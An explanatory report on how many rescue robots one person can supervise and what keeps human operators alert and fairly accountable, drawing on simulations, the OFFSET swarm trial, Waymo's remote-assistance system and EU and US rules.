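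The table leaves out unnoticed problems, which do more harm as the load rises. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact*, found that when operators were busier, their inattention kept vehicles waiting longer. Including this effect made the simulations more accurate.

The average wait is also a poor guide to the most dangerous moments. In the team of six, just over half of the requests get an immediate answer, and the rest wait about 46 seconds on average. That is acceptable for a robot stalled against a rock, but if a robot is sliding toward a drop and the operator has ten seconds to stop it, the operator can't help while driving another robot out of a gap.

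Requests in a real disaster are also likely to cluster. Smoke can blind several robots in the same passage, and a lost radio relay can cut off a whole group. An operator who is busy only 10% of the time may still face two emergencies at once. Robots that can stop safely on their own reduce this risk, and so does a second operator. In the textbook model, if two operators share twice as many requests, the average wait at 60% load falls from 45 seconds to 17. But each operator would have to keep track of twice as many robots, so each request might take longer.

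### What happens when people get more robots

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings tested team size by having twelve people use two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from an unfamiliar maze. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something on camera. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

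Teams collected more objects as they grew from two robots to six, but not from six to eight. Teams of six and eight also lost more robots than smaller ones, so the best size was between four and six. The right choice depends on how much it matters to lose a robot. A rescue service that could replace its robots cheaply might accept the losses of a larger team, but a service with only six robots probably wouldn't.

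Crandall and Cummings used simulations to estimate which robot an operator should help at each moment, and operators with larger teams chose that robot less often. The screen showed a warning beside each robot that needed something, but the operators still had to decide which warning mattered most.

The experiment also showed a weakness in fan-out formulas. People with only two robots had time to keep correcting their routes, which shortened the measured neglect time. With eight robots, the same people left each one alone for much longer, so the simple formula gave a higher fan-out when measurements came from a larger group of robots. The version that included waiting times gave more consistent estimates, but they were lower than the four to six robots that worked best in practice. Anyone who wants to know whether one person can manage six robots should test with six, because measurements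 from two may be misleading.

### Robots that depend on one another

Robots searching separate rooms need little coordination, but in some tasks one robot's progress depends on another's. Coordination demand is the share of a robot's neglect time that the operator must spend on other robots to coordinate them with it. If a robot can work alone for 100 seconds but the operator must spend 40 of those seconds on its partner, its coordination demand is 0.4 and the operator has 60 seconds free.

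In one experiment, 14 people each used two simulated robots to push a box along a corridor. Coordination demand, the share of an operator's time spent coordinating the robots, was 1 when they drove both robots by hand. It fell when they could set waypoints and let both robots move at once. For the same model of robot, coordination demand was higher with a less capable partner than with an identical one, because uneven pushing required more corrections.

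A second experiment was closer to rescue work. Nineteen people searched a simulated building with three robots that made maps and three that carried cameras. They could record a victim's position only if a camera robot found the victim in an area a mapping robot had already covered. When each mapping robot automatically followed a camera robot, the coordination demand of the camera robots fell sharply and people spent less time giving commands. They also found slightly more victims, although that difference could have been due to chance.

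Low coordination demand can mean that the operator is ignoring some of the robots, which then don't help find people. One participant stopped using two of the robots after five minutes, and another ignored two camera robots throughout.

Wang and Lewis, in *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, tested automatic coordination with 14 people and three simulated search robots. In one condition, the robots planned their own routes and avoided areas that their teammates intended to search, but the operator could step in. In the other, the operator had to direct every robot. People covered more ground and found somewhat more victims when the robots coordinated themselves. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coordination, because the manually controlled robots also couldn't plan their own routes.

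Unexpectedly, the people who found the most victims were those who switched between robots most often. Switching may have given them more chances to spot someone on camera as the robots moved. Better operators may also switch more, so the result doesn't mean that a service should tell its operators to switch more often. But it suggests that when a person has to look through each robot's camera, leaving a robot unattended for long periods can lead to missed victims, a problem that data on robot speed and position don't reveal.

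Robots can allocate some of the work themselves, as the Australian team's robots did by bidding for tasks. Filtering reports can save even more of the operator's time. Suppose six robots together need 36 minutes of help an hour and send 120 detections that take 20 seconds each to check. That is 76 minutes of work an hour, more than one person can do. If software merges repeated sightings and leaves 30 detections, the total falls to 46 minutes.

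Robots can collect more data than any realistic number of people could check. In an interview with Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025), Robin Murphy, a pioneer of rescue robotics, discussed AI that assesses building damage in drone images taken after hurricanes. The drones can produce 60 gigabytes of images a day, which Murphy said was too much even for five people.

### Team sizes in simulations and in the field

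Evidence on team size is limited and comes mostly from simulations. In *How many Robots is too many?*, Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski searched for research since 2000 on one person controlling several robots, and only 35 of the 658 records they found met their criteria. The table combines results from different kinds of work.

| Source | Setting | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|
| Studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell | Simulations with varying autonomy | 1–12 aircraft or 1–8 ground vehicles |
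| Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* | Analysis of semi-autonomous driving in desert and woodland | 2 |
| Crandall and Cummings | Collecting objects in a simulated maze | 4–6 |
| Robinson and colleagues | Searching a real test course | 3–4 |
| Jiang and colleagues (2026) | Exploring a real outdoor course with help requests | 1 |

The figures mean different things. Crandall and Cummings found the team size that worked best, and Scholtz estimated what would be feasible. Robinson and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues chose their team sizes in advance, so their trials don't show that a larger team would have failed. *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?* (Moran, 2025) reports a Coventry University finding that one person can safely monitor up to five driverless cars.

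One person oversaw far more robots in OFFSET, a DARPA programme that developed swarms of air and ground robots for small infantry units in cities. The programme ran six field experiments, the last at Fort Campbell in November 2021, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). Adams, Hamell and Walker studied the workload of one team's swarm commanders at that experiment in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). On the main days of data collection, a single commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

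The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the mock town as a model on a table. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan with several phases, and the commander decided when to start each phase. The commander could also order a new tactic, such as inspecting the outside of a building. Software then picked suitable vehicles nearby, and the vehicles planned their own routes. Drones returned to the launch area by themselves when they finished. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback who chooses a play and makes small adjustments.

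Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from sensor readings of heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates counted as overload, or about 32 minutes in 17 hours. ZME Science reports that overload often came more from creating new tactics or reconsidering assignments than from the number of robots.

This is strong evidence that one person can direct a very large group when software handles the individual robots, but weaker evidence about how hard the work is. There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. That average could hide many moments of overload for someone who spends hours studying a crowded display. Rain also forced the team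 to run one day's shifts indoors with only simulated vehicles.

The swarm result is consistent with the best team size of four to six in the maze. The maze operator had to give every robot its next destination and help it pick up each object, while the swarm commander mostly dealt with groups. Eighty drones carrying out eight tactics might therefore need about as much attention as eight separate robots. Losing a single vehicle also mattered less in the swarm, because each cost between about $750 and $3,900 and any that the exercise's simulated enemies disabled went back for revival without being told. An operator can't treat a rescue robot beside a trapped survivor as a replaceable member of a group.

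### Deciding which robot to help first

Taking robots' requests in order of arrival is simple, but it can delay high-priority tasks. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warn that such delays can have catastrophic consequences, and suggest that software could help operators direct their attention.

One way to rank requests is to divide the harm from each minute of delay by the minutes of attention the request needs. Suppose a jammed robot is blocking a passage and keeping three robots from searching, and driving it out will take four minutes. Elsewhere, two robots have run out of tasks, and giving them both new waypoints will take one minute.

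| Order | Search time lost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed robot first | 3 robots × 4 min + 2 robots × 5 min | 22 robot-minutes |
| Waypoints first | 2 robots × 1 min + 3 robots × 5 min | 17 robot-minutes |

The blockage does more harm per minute, but the waypoints should come first because they take less time. Their score is 2 ÷ 1 = 2, compared with 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 for the jammed robot.

This rule works when losses build up steadily. It fails when a delay does no harm until a deadline, after which everything is lost, as with a robot whose battery will die in three minutes. That robot's request should move to the front while there is still time to help, and drop down the list once there isn't. The ranking should also reflect how likely help is to work. A robot with a broken leg may lose a lot of search time, but an operator can't repair it from the base station.

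Danger to people still takes priority over search time. When approval is mandatory, a robot must never go ahead without it just because its request ranks low. If new requests keep arriving, a minor request could wait forever unless its priority rises with time.

To test a ranking before a mission, a team needs a model of what the robots and the operator will do. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme) describes how to build one from logs of past missions. The logs record the state of every vehicle at each moment and which one the operator was helping. From these, the researchers estimate how well a vehicle performs with and without attention, how long the operator takes to choose a vehicle, and which one the operator tends to choose. A simulation combines the estimates, and designers can change one part to see how the rest are affected. The model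 assumes that vehicles are independent, so it would not capture the effect of the jammed robot that blocks three others.

A ranked list can itself take up too much attention, as the schedule suggestions did for the drone operators. It should probably show only the top few requests and let the operator choose a different one, because the operator may know, for example, that a low-ranked robot is the only one near a room where neighbours heard voices.

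### When one robot needs more than one person

Disaster robotics has a long-standing argument against putting one person in charge of many robots. Murphy has argued that search and rescue needs at least two operators per robot because of the demands of the task, the design of the robots and the need to protect the operators. For example, an operator absorbed in a video feed at the edge of a rubble pile may not notice the pile shifting.

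The case for a second operator grew out of work with robots that could do little alone. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) reports that all the robots used at the World Trade Center in 2001 were teleoperated. Operators had to steer around debris while looking for victims and signs of collapse, and these jobs require attention to different parts of the picture. Better autonomous navigation can take over much of the steering, which weakens this reason for a second operator.

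Autonomy doesn't remove the need for people to work with the robots. Murphy told Uncrewed Systems Technology that the researchers had first assumed all their robots would be autonomous, but found that operations "have to be co-operative". A structural engineer and a medic may both need the same robot's camera, one to judge a cracked beam and the other to judge an injury. One person can do two jobs only if they have the skills for both and can look at what each requires at the same time.

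The two sides also count different people. Fan-out counts only the person who directs the robots, while Murphy's ratio also includes those who keep the operation safe. The OFFSET swarm had one commander, but other team members watched the vehicles for safety, changed drone batteries and ran the software that assigned tasks. On the Australian test course, most missions had four people, including safety observers, looking after three robots. Reporting only one person for either trial would mislead a service deciding how many people to send.

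One person can reasonably direct several robots when they navigate reliably, work independently and can wait safely for help. A robot needs someone's full attention, and perhaps a second person's, when it is under manual control, moving close to a survivor or sending images that a specialist needs to assess. A mission can shift between these situations within a minute. If one of six robots reaches a survivor who needs to talk to a medic for half an hour, the medic can take over that robot while the operator oversees the other five. If the operator has to handle the conversation, the other five need a new operator or a safe place to stop.

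## Staying ready and answerable when interaction is rare

An operator can have a great deal of responsibility even when the robot needs little attention. How much depends on the harm a wrong decision could do, what the operator has authority over, and what the operator is supposed to notice, none of which the intervention ratio measures.

### One minute of action in a 100-minute mission

Suppose three robots search a collapsed apartment block for 100 minutes, and the operator acts for only 60 seconds, or 1% of the mission.

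| Minute | What the operator does | Seconds | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Limits the robots to floors that a structural engineer has approved | 12 | Where all three robots can go for the rest of the mission |
| 24 | Confirms that an image shows a survivor | 15 | Whether four rescuers enter the building |
| 47 | Sets a waypoint for a slow robot | 6 | About two minutes of search time |
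| 58 | Refuses a robot's request to push a jammed door | 7 | The safety of a crew working under the same wall |
| 71 | Presses the emergency stop | 2 | Whether a robot hits a rescuer |
| 90 | Reports that the robots have finished the last floor | 18 | Whether the incident commander ends the search |

The operator's only unplanned interventions were the waypoint and the emergency stop, which together took eight seconds, or 0.13% of the mission. The stop mattered far more than the waypoint, though it took a third of the time.

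A few more seconds can also be much more useful at one moment than at another. Suppose looking at the image of the survivor for another 15 seconds would cut the chance of a false confirmation from 10% to 5%. A false confirmation would waste half an hour for each of four rescuers, or 120 person-minutes in total. The longer look would therefore save an average of six person-minutes and sometimes keep rescuers out of a dangerous building, but it would delay help by 15 seconds if the survivor is real.

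The operator remains in charge of the robots even when taking no action. The 12-second decision at the start limits what the robots can do for the other 97 minutes. At minute 40, the operator is doing nothing, but is choosing to leave the robots alone. The incident commander has more authority than the operator, despite never touching the controls.

For much of the 99 minutes with no log entries, the operator had a duty to watch for problems. The operator could stop the robot at minute 71 only because they were watching it. If they had been studying another screen, the robot might have injured someone.

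### Why readiness fades

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who must also watch for rare failures and then take over in difficult conditions, using skills they have had little chance to practise. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which applies the argument to software security, stresses that more reliable automation makes takeovers rarer and more demanding. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

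When automation fails, people who have only been supervising it tend to respond more slowly or less accurately than people who were doing the task themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The supervisor may not know what has been happening, may have stopped paying attention, may be out of practice, or may trust the system too much to check it, and these problems can occur together. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes how loss of skill can become a vicious cycle. For example, a team that no longer drives its robots well has good reason to drive them even less.

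Attention can fade within a single mission. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* describes an experiment by Mackworth in which people watching a simulated radar display for rare signals became markedly less accurate within 30 minutes. A review of research on air traffic controllers, *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, reports lapses in quiet periods as well as under heavy workloads. Sometimes neither the controller nor the supervisor notices them.

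Waits of less than two minutes are enough to slow people's reactions. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had 12 people supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, watching four flight readings and judging 152 times whether the autopilot's latest change followed a rule. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds, and people reacted more slowly after longer waits. They gave no answer in about a tenth of the trials. An operator of reliable robots might wait 20 minutes, far longer than any wait tested, so the experiment suggests that the operator would react more slowly, but not by how much.

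*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared different amounts of automation in a larger experiment. In it, 204 people managed simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, software found aircraft that were on course to pass too close together and moved one to a new altitude. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the person decided what to do. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

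People with less automation resolved the missed conflicts faster, even though everyone had practised the whole task by hand for half an hour beforehand. People also resolved fewer missed conflicts when they felt busier or more tired than they usually did during the experiment.

The results on trust were less consistent. People resolved more of the missed conflicts when their trust was above their own average, but an earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues had linked rising trust to slower responses. High trust by itself is therefore a poor warning sign. It does harm when it exceeds the system's reliability, and in both experiments the software was right most of the time.

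Caution also seems to wear off quickly after a failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked the work of software agents, which sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of 24 defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small and come from office work, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. A greater worry for rescue is that people were often highly confident after missing a defect, and that seeing the previous round's results did not make their confidence more accurate.

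A more reliable robot can be safer even if its operator gets less practice. Suppose a robot gets into serious trouble ten times in a mission and a well-practised operator saves it 95% of the time. On average, 0.5 incidents end badly. A robot that gets into trouble only twice will come to less harm as long as its out-of-practice operator saves it more than 75% of the time. Bainbridge's argument is a reason to measure how well people handle the remaining failures, since a drop in failures could hide the fact that operators are getting worse at recovering from them.

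### What robot operators fail to notice

How much an operator needs to know changes during a mission. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (Senaratne, Tian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the situation awareness an operator needs at a given moment from the awareness the operator has. An operator may need almost none while a robot crosses open ground by itself, but a lot when it is beside a drop. The researchers interviewed 16 people with repeated experience of working with robots, six of them in disaster response, and sorted the mismatches between needed and actual awareness into five kinds.

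| Mismatch | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | The operator notices late | Two robots tried to pass each other in a narrow tunnel while the operator was busy on another screen |
| Loss | The operator never notices | A robot went into a concrete ditch while the operator was attending to a different robot |
| Inaccuracy | The operator believes something false | An operator sent a robot back to a door that had since closed |
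| Incompleteness | The operator lacks part of the picture | An operator could not tell why the software had distributed the robots as it had |
| Excess | The operator follows more than the task requires | Tracking every detail of every robot |

Eleven of the 16 described acting too late, nine described failing to act at all, and eleven reported faulty actions, such as misjudging the ground. Twelve said mismatches had led to damage or risk to the surroundings or to people.

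These figures are numbers of participants rather than incidents. Four participants described operators who lost patience with a slow robot and forced it up a rocky slope, where it rolled over and broke the drone on its back. All four worked with the same search and rescue system, so they may have been recalling a single event. Fourteen of the 16 participants also worked in robotics research or engineering, and none considered themselves a novice, so less experienced users, such as firefighters who use a robot twice a year, might have different problems.

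The interviews suggest that too little trust can reduce operators' awareness as much as too much trust. Operators who doubt a robot may "babysit" it and lose sight of the others, while overconfident operators may not look at any of them. Asking operators to be more careful could therefore reduce their awareness if they respond by staring at one robot.

Some mismatches are beyond the operator's control. One participant said that when communication failed, awareness of what was happening to the robot became "null and void".

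### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless car companies avoid part of this problem by not asking people to watch. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. A car asks a specific question, an agent answers, and the car's software decides whether to follow the advice. The car must therefore notice trouble itself, and the agent must give a good answer with little background.

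This arrangement can leave a few people covering many vehicles. According to Waymo's figures from 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week. If every car had been on the road and every agent constantly busy, each car could have had at most 1.4 minutes of human attention an hour. With half the cars on the road, the limit would have been 2.8 minutes.

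The arrangement works only if a car can wait safely for an answer or do without one. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, says a truck should stay safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Rescue robots often have nowhere comparable to stop, and they can't count on a radio link or a large pool of people. The Waymo ratio therefore doesn't indicate how many robots a rescue operator can oversee.

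The public still doesn't know how often the cars request help. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned in February 2026 refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The only figure the report cites for an individual's workload comes from a 2021 report in which an anonymous former Waymo operator claimed to intervene about 30 times a day, and that figure is weak evidence about the cars of 2026.

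In its letter to the senator, Waymo calls the number of requests immaterial because the cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to judging the cars' driving by the number. But the number of requests each agent handles would show whether agents are overloaded, or so idle that their attention may wander. Waymo could address its objection by publishing both how many requests the cars send and how many answers they use.

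Safety can depend on a brief answer from a remote agent. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

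A Waymo car had stopped correctly by itself, but it then acted on a wrong answer from a human agent, which made the outcome worse. Waymo describes its agents' answers as advice that the car can reject. But calling a person's input "advice" does little to reduce their responsibility if the machine usually follows it.

The senator's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images. The NTSB says the agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of agents with Philippine licences is an unlikely explanation. A slow connection is also a weak explanation, since Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and the car was standing still. Investigators have not yet established what the agent saw or why they answered as they did.

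Remote agents also have duties that a count of driving questions leaves out. After another Waymo car struck a student, who reported minor injuries, an agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. A rescue operator might likewise have a quiet shift until an accident happens, and then have to report it, warn a crew and move the other robots out of the way.

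### What helps people stay ready

Alerts have the most direct support from robot trials. When Jiang and colleagues tested learned alerts on a real robot, it explored more ground and its operators reported less workload. Senaratne and colleagues found that sound alerts were already common, and two of their interviewees wanted short spoken messages instead of beeps. But a robot can alert operators only to trouble it detects. Jiang and colleagues also warn that infrequent requests may leave the operator less aware of the situation. If a visible failure makes operators more attentive for only one task, an alert won't keep them attentive for the next hour.

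**Scheduled checks** can catch problems that set off no alarm. Ten of the 16 people in the interview study regularly scanned their screens, and some set a limit on how long they would leave any robot unobserved. Remembering to scan takes effort when they are concentrating on something else. Nine interviewees suggested that software could track where operators look and remind them when a scan is overdue.

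The evidence for such tracking is mixed. Ficarella and colleagues predicted slow reactions from eye movements better than chance, but *Looks Fine to Me* found that physical signals varied too much between people to be of much use as a general warning. A simple timer avoids this problem.

A check should also ask the operator for something that requires looking. Someone who only has to click "all well" every ten minutes will probably learn to do so automatically. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), researchers paused a simulation five times and asked people what each ground vehicle was doing and what would happen next. A rescue mission can't stop for a survey, but the team could ask one such question in a quiet moment. Operators may start to watch for what they expect to be asked about, so the questions need to vary.

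**Summaries** are meant to help an operator who returns to a robot after doing something else. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) describes search and rescue indicators that condense sensor readings into scores for factors such as risk to the robot or signs of human activity. A score can direct attention quickly, but it can't reveal a danger that the sensors missed. The summary should therefore also show the latest image, its age, and what the robot is trying to do. Nine participants in Senaratne and colleagues' study wanted to be able to ask a robot for its reasons, though some warned that a long explanation could waste the time available to act.

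Practice is the obvious remedy for lost skill, and it matters most for actions that normal work never requires. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at two miles per hour. By February 2026 nobody had used it outside training, so training was the only way to keep in practice. Waymo retrains all its agents every six months but has published no evidence that this interval is short enough to preserve the skill.

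Practice has less effect on complacency. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey that found complacency in both experts and novices, and found that it resists training and instruction. Drills should therefore include unexpected failures and show operators afterwards what they missed. Robinson and colleagues explain that operators at the Subterranean Challenge learned immediately from the scoring system whether each report was correct. Operators in a real disaster may never find out, so exercises have to supply that feedback.

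**Workload limits** have good experimental support, because the air traffic study linked both fatigue and high workload to missed conflicts. The right limit is less clear. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts with mandatory breaks away from their workstations, receive fatigue training, and can report fatigue without punishment. These protections are sensible, but they don't show that someone is as alert in the eleventh hour as in the first. A rescue service could test this by giving its operators the same simulated emergency at different points in a shift.

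Operators may disengage if their workload is reduced too far. One way to avoid this is to leave them some useful work, such as choosing search priorities, even if the software could do it. The air traffic results suggest that people who take part in a task recover faster when the software fails. The work should be easy to drop, though, because a robot may need help while the operator is doing it.

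**A second person** can watch for danger while the first checks images, and can take over from someone who is tired. Of the remedies discussed here, this one has the least direct evidence from research on rescue robots. Two people looking at the same misleading screen may make the same mistake, and each may assume that the other is checking. A second reviewer will probably add more if they judge an image before hearing the first reviewer's opinion. Either person should be able to press the emergency stop alone, because waiting for both to agree would delay it.

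If a service can adopt only some of these measures, it should begin with reliable alerts, rested operators and realistic drills. Summaries and gaze tracking are worth trying, but a service shouldn't reduce its staff because it expects them to work.

### When it is fair to hold someone responsible

An organisation can name a person as responsible for a robot without giving them real control over it. A person needs at least four things before others can fairly blame them for an outcome.

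| Condition | What the operator needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A view of the facts that matter, and of how old they are | The map shows a doorway that collapsed five minutes ago |
| Time | Long enough to notice, understand and act | The robot falls before the operator can react |
| Authority | The right to refuse, delay or stop without punishment | The operator must get a commander's permission to stop a robot |
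| A workable means of acting | A command that reaches the robot and has the intended effect | Rock blocks the stop signal |

A team can check the time condition before a mission. Suppose a robot moving at half a metre per second comes within four metres of a drop, which leaves eight seconds to stop it. If a typical operator takes four seconds to notice, three to understand and one to press the stop, and the signal takes another second, the robot will go over the edge. The team could slow the robot down, make it stop by itself or alert the operator earlier. If it does none of these, its instruction to "watch for drops" doesn't make the operator responsible for the fall.

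When a condition for holding the operator responsible is missing, responsibility shifts toward the people who designed the robot, chose the staffing or approved the mission. The operator may still share it if they knew they couldn't see or stop the robot and told nobody. The operator is also responsible for how they use the control they have.

In the school bus case, the agent could answer the question and had time to think because the car was stationary. Whether it is fair to blame the agent depends mainly on what the images showed. If the flashing lights and stop arms were clearly visible, the agent made a serious mistake; otherwise, the design of the request was at fault. Either way, Waymo is responsible for a system in which one wrong answer could send the car past the bus.

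Philosophers and lawyers discuss these questions under the name "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two requirements. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

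On this view, control doesn't require constant interaction. A robot that reliably stays out of an area where a crew is working may be under better control than one whose operator approves every move without looking. Critics reply that the requirements are hard to test, since nobody can list every reason that should guide a robot in a disaster. The person to whom an outcome is traced may also have understood the system well but had no way to stop it. The idea is useful for designing a mission, but people also need the time and means to intervene.

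Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can take the blame for a failure despite having had limited control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB found that the driver's distraction caused the crash, but also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for failing to guard against complacency.

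One reply to Elish is that some operators really are negligent, and the driver in Tempe had a clear duty to watch the road. Another is that excusing operators could weaken their reason to stay alert. Both replies are sound, but they justify only part of the blame placed on operators. A company that puts one person in front of a usually reliable machine for hours can expect that person's attention to lapse, as decades of research have found. An inquiry should therefore examine the working conditions as closely as the final few seconds.

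### What the law requires

European and US rules define some duties for people who oversee autonomous machines, but they fit rescue robots unevenly.

| Rule | What it requires | Status | Does it cover rescue robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers must design high-risk AI so that people can understand, override and stop it | Adopted in 2024, with high-risk duties originally due from August 2026 | Some, depending on their purpose |
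| EU Machinery Regulation | Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines need a function for remote supervision | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Ground robots, unless designed for military or police use |
| US drone rules, Part 107 | A remote pilot is responsible for the flight and must normally keep the drone in sight | In force | Small drones outdoors |
| US drone rules, Part 108 | Organisations would assign people to supervise flights beyond visual line of sight | Proposed in August 2025 | Drones outdoors, including some public safety work |

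Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes close to setting the conditions under which overseers can fairly be held responsible. It requires that they be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and halt it safely. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act generally requires two people to separately verify a match made by remote biometric identification, but it has no such rule for confirming that a robot has found a survivor.

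These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list includes AI that sets priorities for sending emergency services or sorts patients in emergency care, so a robot that ranks casualties could well be covered. A robot that only maps a tunnel isn't on the list, but it could still count as high-risk if its AI performs a safety function that product law requires an outside body to assess. Systems used exclusively for military purposes are exempt. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to as late as December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A rescue service should check the current timetable before relying on these dates.

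The Machinery Regulation is more specific and harder to reconcile with rescue work. The supervisory function it requires must give a person an accurate view of the machine and warn them of dangers that require them to intervene. The person can use it only to start or stop the machine, or to move it to a safe position and state. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active.

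The requirement makes sense for an autonomous loader in a quarry. But an underground robot that explores beyond radio range can't give anyone a current view, so it would have to stop at the point where autonomy becomes useful. The requirement applies "where relevant", which may leave room for other safeguards, but a manufacturer would have to justify them.

In the United States, Part 107 gives the remote pilot final authority over a flight and normally allows each person to fly only one drone at a time. Operators can apply for waivers of this limit and the rule that the drone must stay in sight, and public agencies can also fly under separate authorisations. The proposed Part 108 would move much of the responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation. An operations supervisor would have overall responsibility for the organisation's flights, and flight coordinators would oversee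 the drones and step in when necessary. This arrangement suits highly autonomous drones better, provided the coordinators have enough time and information to act.

Neither set of drone rules applies to ground robots or to flights inside a building or mine. Remote assistance for driverless cars has no federal standards either, according to the senator's office. When a robot searches a collapsed building in the United States, the operator's duties therefore come mostly from the rescue service's own procedures. These should state who can stop the robot, who can send in a crew, and what happens when nobody can watch.
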